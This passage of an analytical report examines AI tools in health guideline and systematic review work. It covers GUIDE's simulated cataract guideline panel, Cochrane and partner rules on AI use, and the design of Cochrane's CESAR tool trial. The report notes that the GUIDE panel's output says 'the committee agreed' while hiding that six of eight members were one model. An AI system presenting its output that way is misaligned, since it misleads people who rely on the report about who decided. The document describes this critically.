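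The human group also rated the evidence on glasses as moderate, but with an interval from 0.30 to 0.53. Both groups had pooled the same two trials. On the logarithmic scale used for such calculations, GUIDE's interval is about 6.5 times as wide, which suggests that its software used a more cautious method for small numbers of trials. A moderate rating fits the human group's result but not GUIDE's. A test that scored GUIDE by its agreement with people would still have marked its rating as correct.

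The human group's tables have faults too. The row on glare after multifocal lenses gives the number of trials as 12 but lists only ten. Its estimate and upper limit match GUIDE's exactly, although GUIDE's include the two rejected studies. This may be a copying mistake, but it raises some doubt about how independently the two sets of tables were prepared.

### What fifteen doctors thought of the result

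Lin and colleagues asked 15 senior doctors with more than ten years' experience in cataract care to rate three recommendations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). None had worked on either update. They saw the recommendations in random order and were not told where each came from, although some may have recognised NICE's.

| Recommendation | Mean score | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|---|
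| NICE, 2017 | 1.53 | 2 of 15 |
| With GUIDE | 3.73 | 10 of 15 |
| People only | 3.87 | 11 of 15 |

Both new versions scored significantly higher than the old one. The difference between the two new versions was not significant (P = 0.588), and the abstract describes their outcomes as comparable. But a high P value shows only that the study did not detect a difference. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.7 points in GUIDE's favour to 1.0 in favour of the human group. To establish equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose a margin beforehand within which a difference would be too small to matter, such as half a point either way, and then show that the whole interval lay within that margin. That would take many more than 15 raters.

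On the paper's other measure, ten doctors agreed with GUIDE's version and two with NICE's. This difference was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but that does not show that the doctors found the two versions equally acceptable.

The scores also don't fully measure quality. The doctors judged whether each statement was appropriate, in line with the evidence and acceptable in practice, but the survey form gave them the statements without any evidence tables, so they could not have noticed the Spanish study or the rating of imprecision. No patients or people who pay for lenses took part. Neither new version mentions monovision, which the 2017 guideline recommends for patients who already have it and want to keep it.

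### Is agreeing with NICE the same as being right?

In the tests on published guidelines, a recommendation counted as good if it matched NICE's. This standard has some merit because NICE documents its methods thoroughly, and a system that often contradicted it on the same evidence would need a very good explanation.

The live test shows the weakness of the measure. If the lens question had been among the 12 in the main test, "do not offer multifocal lenses" would have counted as right and "consider" as wrong. Only two of the 15 doctors agreed with "do not offer". The evidence had grown since 2017, but the disagreement may also come from different values or prices. Both groups' documents cite a price cut of about 60% for lenses in China's national purchasing programme. A committee in England, with a different budget, could accept every number in the evidence tables and still decide against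 multifocal lenses.

As with certainty ratings, researchers would need to give a second human committee the same evidence to measure how often people agree with NICE. They could also have people check each of the system's reasons against the evidence, because a correct recommendation may rest on a study that does not belong in the review.

### What a committee adds

The simulated panel's report on lenses would give any panel a useful list of matters to discuss. It notes that patients differ in how much they mind halos or glasses, that the two economic models it cites had funding from the lens manufacturer, and that patients who can't pay may miss out. A human committee could easily forget one of these points.

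A committee's discussion can also bring in facts that no article contains. NICE's surveillance report describes a proposal to encourage surgeons to offer more patients surgery on both eyes on the same day. A Cochrane review of 14 studies had found lower costs and probably no important difference in outcomes. NICE asked ten experts about the new wording. Six replied, and two objected because they were worried about the small risk of total blindness, whether patients would accept the operation, and teaching hospitals with many complicated cases. NICE then consulted more widely, received seven responses, two of them opposed, and kept the old recommendation. NICE also withdrew the 2017 advice on lens design and material after people challenged it during consultation, even though the evidence favoured certain lenses.

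A simulated panel might well have listed blindness as a risk, but it could not have known how a particular hospital would cope, and it has no stake in the outcome. A virtual patient can repeat what patients have written about halos, but it has no experience of driving at night with the new lenses. The simulated members are also less independent than their titles suggest, because one model plays the surgeon, the economist and the patient. If GPT-4.1 misreads a table, all of them are likely to misread it, and their consensus will look like agreement between independent experts.

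Human committees have their own biases. In the human-only group, half the members were cataract specialists, two of whom had also prepared the evidence, and one was a lay member. Still, a lay member can refuse to sign, and a commissioner has to justify the cost to others.

In the live test, the two specialists joined six simulated members, one of whom was the chair. Screening, extraction and certainty ratings took 51 of the 65 minutes of expert time, which left about 14 for the question, the search and the deliberation. The human committee met over three days. The GUIDE panel's report nevertheless uses the phrase "the committee agreed" throughout, and anyone who read only the report would not learn that six of the eight members were software.

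## Cochrane's rules for AI use and its trial of two tools

Cochrane review authors are supposed to disclose the kind of help that the GUIDE panel left out of its report. In November 2025 Cochrane published a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration (which reviews social policy), JBI (mainly health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng (2025) and 12 colleagues wrote the statement, which appeared in the journals of all four organisations. Cochrane has since begun a trial, CESAR, to find out whether two commercial tools are good enough to recommend to its authors.

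### What authors have to justify and report

Authors who publish with the four organisations can use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and the effect of any errors it makes.

Authors should report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. Flemyng and colleagues list decisions on eligibility, data extraction, risk of bias, certainty ratings, and text about the strength of the evidence or what it implies for practice. Authors generally don't have to report help with spelling, grammar or structure. Language help and judgement can overlap, since a model asked only to tidy a sentence might change "may reduce" to "reduces".

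For each reported use, authors give the tool's name and version, the date, the steps it affected, its limitations and any interest they have in it. They also explain why the tool is sound and suits the review. This explanation is the most demanding part, and Flemyng and colleagues treat it as a trade-off that depends on who will use the review and how much error they can tolerate. In a rapid review, one person often screens the abstracts alone and may miss about 13% of relevant studies, so a model could help as a second screener. Using the same model to replace one of two experienced screeners in a review for a national guideline would be harder to justify.

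The four organisations also expect human oversight but don't specify what kind. Checking a pre-filled form and extracting the data before seeing the model's answers both count as oversight, but the second should leave far fewer errors. In a newer version of the reporting template, authors are at least asked to state the degree of oversight, such as any steps they took to review, verify or override the output.

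The organisations ask developers to publish how their tools work, the terms of use, full reports of their tests, and known limitations and biases. They can't force companies to do this, but authors can hardly justify using a tool without such information, so a company that withholds it may lose customers.

### RAISE and the decision to hand over a task

The position draws on a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, traces the recommendations from an online survey with 164 responses to a first version in September 2024 and three papers in 2025. One paper gives recommendations for each role, from review author to tool developer. Another covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them.

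The joint position cites version 2.1 of RAISE, which was still in development at the time. According to Cochrane's annual methods report (Cochrane, 2026), version 4 came out in early March 2026 with clearer guidance on deciding whether to use a tool for a task. Nine of the 13 people who wrote the joint position also helped write RAISE, so its endorsement of RAISE is not independent.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, apply this part of RAISE to a living review of public health measures against the effects of climate change. The review team wants a tool to screen titles and abstracts. It works through five topics:

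1. **Purpose.** Does the tool's intended use match this task, and are the model version and prompts on record?
2. **Data.** Did the developers test the tool on similar material, and did they keep the test data separate from the training data?
3. **Validation.** Is the performance good enough, and could it change over time?
4. **Usability.** Does the team have the skills, time and money to use the tool reliably?
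5. **Terms and documentation.** Are the licence, privacy terms and disclosure of interests acceptable?

The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or not proceed. Reasons to hold back include no published validation in a relevant context, no way to audit the output, and performance claims that rest only on the developer's own tests, as otto-SR's currently do.

Thomas and Hair also distinguish validation from verification. If AI screens studies, extracts data or assesses quality, review authors should validate it within their own review. If it drafts text or translates a search for another database, a person should verify the output. Validation is difficult for a living review, because a team that finds two eligible studies per update would need years of updates to validate a screener on new records alone.

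### Rules for those who submit evidence, advice for panels

Other organisations have written their own positions, but mostly for people who supply evidence to a panel.

| Organisation | Who has duties | Main duties | What applies to a guideline panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane and its partners | Authors of their reviews | Justify, oversee and report AI use | Nothing directly |
| NICE | Organisations that submit evidence, including manufacturers | Discuss plans with NICE, justify and declare AI use, validate the methods, keep people involved | Nothing directly |
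| Canada's Drug Agency | Organisations that submit evidence | As for NICE, with added ethical principles and Canadian law | Nothing directly |
| Guidelines International Network | Groups that develop guidelines | None that are binding | Advice on reporting, expertise and funding |

NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* keeps the submitting organisation accountable for everything it sends. If a more explainable method would work, the organisation should present that first and use the less transparent one as a supplement. NICE also wants AI to augment human involvement, not replace it. The document is a position statement, which NICE slides (2026) describe as preliminary guidance for methods still in development. The slides also list much bolder ideas for the future, including simulated committees and complete literature reviews by systems "trusted to perform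 without human intervention".

Canada's Drug Agency adopted all of NICE's positions with minor changes. Its *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes data extraction by language models as less well established than their use in searching and screening. According to Smart & Biggar's *Canada's Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods*, the agency's July 2026 guidance covers extracting variables from sources such as patient records, not conducting systematic reviews.

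The Guidelines International Network's *Principles for Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Guideline Enterprise*, by Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, advises panels that choose to use AI to report its use in a structured way, involve AI experts and set aside money for it, but leaves the details flexible. *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* describes an AI extension that the network is preparing for a widely used checklist for guideline developers. The extension is meant to help them plan and report their use of AI.

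A panel may therefore receive a review whose authors declared every use of AI, then ask a chatbot to draft the paragraphs on cost and equity. Invented references are more likely in those paragraphs, and the panel has only voluntary principles to guide it.

### Why Cochrane needed its own trial

Published tests often lack details needed to justify using a tool. Lai and colleagues examined 229 studies of language models in systematic reviews, covering 440 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for completeness of reporting was 0.52. The average was 0.30 for model details and 0.12 for study protocol information.

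In all but one of the tasks (99.8%), the researchers did not report locking the test set before they refined their prompts. Locking means setting the test records aside until the prompts are final. Otherwise researchers can try several prompts on the same records and publish the best score, part of which is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 40 eligible studies, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the prompts make independent errors, there is about an 81% chance that at least one will find at least 39 of the studies. The team could then report a sensitivity of at least 97.5% for a prompt that will find 90% of studies in the next review. Real prompts tend to miss the same studies, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

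Flemyng and Lenkewitz use the example of two medical students to make the same point. Kai scores 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, and Ren scores 68% without seeing it. Kai may know more than Ren, but we can't tell from the scores.

Some researchers may have locked their test sets without reporting it. The anhedonia team, for example, excluded from the later test the records it had used to refine its prompts. Lai and colleagues also rated 60.6% of their assessments of study quality as low risk, so those ratings can't have depended much on whether anyone reported a lock. Still, if neither report mentions the precaution, a reader can't tell whether the test records were also used in development. The studies reported better performance than a comparator in 64.8% of tasks and readiness for practical use in 47.5%, though they nearly always qualified the claim of readiness.

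### How CESAR compares tools with people

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial inside ongoing Cochrane reviews, where nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a developer can't tune a tool to them. The design comes from the platform trials of the covid-19 pandemic, in which researchers compared several drugs with one control group, dropped those that failed and added new ones without starting again.

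CESAR starts with Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and keeps five other tools in reserve. The researchers plan to include 10 to 15 review updates, chosen for convenience, and to allocate the tools by block randomisation, which keeps the numbers assigned to each tool about equal. They compare three ways of screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data:

- two trained people work independently, which is the shared comparator for both tools
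- a person and the tool work together
- the tool works alone

If the researchers score the last two against the same answers, they can see how many errors the person removes and introduces. The six-review study of Claude left that question open.

The researchers also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether recall stays the same. This can reveal random variation between runs, but not the effect of a supplier replacing the model a few months later, which matters more to a living review. Other measures include the time from starting a task to verified output and a standard usability questionnaire.

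The researchers will examine how mistakes affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings, which may be the most useful part of the study for guideline panels. In the kidney stone review, for example, they could add back a trial the tool missed, repeat the analysis, and check whether the benefit still exceeds the panel's threshold and the certainty rating stays the same. Many people accept AI provided it doesn't change a review's conclusions, but nobody has measured how often it does. Cochrane describes CESAR as the first study to quantify such effects.

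Gartlehner, the principal investigator, works partly for RTI International, a research institute that partners with Nested Knowledge and bought a stake in the company in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this and reports no personal relationship with the company and no use of either tool in evidence synthesis. The conflict still matters because classifying an error as major or moderate takes judgment. Using adjudicators who don't know which tool made the error would reduce the risk of bias. It would also help to know whether Gartlehner, one of the leaders of the AI Methods Group, took part when the group ranked the tools.

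The project was due to run from 5 March to 30 November 2026, according to the University for Continuing Education Krems. In September, Cochrane expected findings later in the year, but the researchers do not appear to have published any interim or final results by early December.

### When the researchers drop a tool

The researchers set limits in advance for removing a tool after an interim analysis. Most measures have two limits, and crossing either is enough.

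| Measure | Drop the tool if its result is | Also drop it if even an optimistic estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity, full texts only | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Share of items with a major error | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | Below 57 | Below 75 |

For screening, the 80% limit applies to the observed sensitivity, and the 95% limit applies to the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. A tool with an observed sensitivity of 90% can therefore stay as long as that upper end reaches 95%. Whether it does depends on the number of eligible studies, as these invented results show.

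| Eligible studies found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% | Drop, because 75% is below 80% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% | Keep |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% | Drop, because 94% is below 95% |
| 196 of 200 | 98% | 95% to 99% | Keep |

A tool that finds 18 of 20 studies could have a true sensitivity as low as 68%, which would be unacceptable, or as high as 99%, which would be excellent. It stays in the trial because there isn't enough evidence to remove it. With 20 studies and this method of calculating the interval, the researchers drop a tool only if it misses at least four. A tool with a true sensitivity of 80% would stay in about 41% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 95% would be dropped less than 2% of the time. This rule makes sense in a trial designed to avoid losing good tools early, but staying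 in the trial doesn't mean a tool has been approved.

Each CESAR tool will probably be tested on few eligible studies. The 12 Cochrane reviews in the otto-SR study originally had about five eligible studies each. If each tool handles seven updates with five new eligible studies apiece, it will be tested on 35 studies. It could miss five, or 14%, and still stay in the trial.

Gartlehner's slides call the 95% limit a "non-inferiority margin", which is an unusual use of the term. In a drug trial, the margin is the largest acceptable shortfall against the comparator, and researchers must rule out a larger one. CESAR's limit involves no comparison with the human team, and the tool needs only a chance of reaching it.

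Another problem with the rule for major errors is that the slides use the upper end of the interval for both kinds of limit, but for errors the lower end is the optimistic one. Suppose a tool makes 20 major errors in 1,000 items, or 2%, with an interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. The researchers would keep the tool if they used the lower end but have to drop it if they used the upper end, even though its observed error rate is better than both limits. They probably intend to use the lower end, since the explanation on the slide refers to the "most optimistic estimate".

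The trial has no limits on how long a tool takes, how much its results vary between runs, or how much it affects the meta-analysis, so a tool could be slower than two people and still remain in the trial.

### Would people pass?

The six-review extraction study shows roughly how demanding the limits are. Its AI-assisted team had a sensitivity of 89.4%, just below the 90% limit, and its human-only team had a sensitivity of 86.5%, so CESAR's researchers would have dropped both methods. With more than 9,000 items, neither team's interval would have come close to 98%.

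This comparison depends on what counts as a missed item. The six-review study evidently counted most wrong values as missed, which lowered sensitivity. If CESAR counts only omitted values as missed, the same teams would have had sensitivities of about 94%, because they omitted 5.5% and 6.5% of items. Both teams would then pass the 90% limit but fail the 98% one.

The two studies define a major error more similarly, as one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. The CESAR limits for major errors apparently come from the earlier study, in which the AI-assisted team made major errors in 2.5% of items and the human-only team in 2.7%, both below the 3% limit. If the items were independent, the human-only team's interval would run from about 2.4% to 3.0%, so whether it passed would depend on which end the researchers used.

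The human comparator in CESAR may do better than these teams, since two people will work independently instead of one checking the other. But this is far from certain, because independent extraction was only slightly more accurate than verification in the randomised trial of extraction methods described at the start. If the human teams in CESAR also fall short of 98%, the researchers could remove a tool that is more accurate than the people it would assist.

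### Limits drawn from a survey

The limits for sensitivity come from a survey of what people expect of AI. Three quarters of respondents expected a screening sensitivity above 80%, and three quarters expected one below 95%. The researchers used these two figures because, as Cochrane acknowledges, there is no agreement on what performance is good enough.

This has some advantages. The researchers had to choose limits before seeing any results, and publishing a survey is more open than picking a number in a meeting. Review teams are also unlikely to adopt a tool that performs worse than they expect.

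But the survey is a weak basis for a standard. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports 92 responses to a form open for a month to anyone with interest or experience. Some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant in the questions. A different group might have produced different limits, and even a large, well-informed group would only have told the researchers what people hope for. A limit on sensitivity also doesn't account for the size of the missed trials.

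It would be better to compare the tools with the human teams in the same reviews. The researchers could drop a tool when it is clearly worse than the human teams by more than an agreed margin, and base that margin on how the extra errors affect the pooled estimates and certainty ratings. CESAR will collect the data for this, provided the researchers check the human teams' answers as carefully as the tools'.

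A tool's effect on review conclusions would be the most relevant standard, but such effects are probably too rare to guide an interim decision. Even if a tool changed no certainty ratings in all 15 updates, it could still change the rating in up to about 18% of similar reviews.
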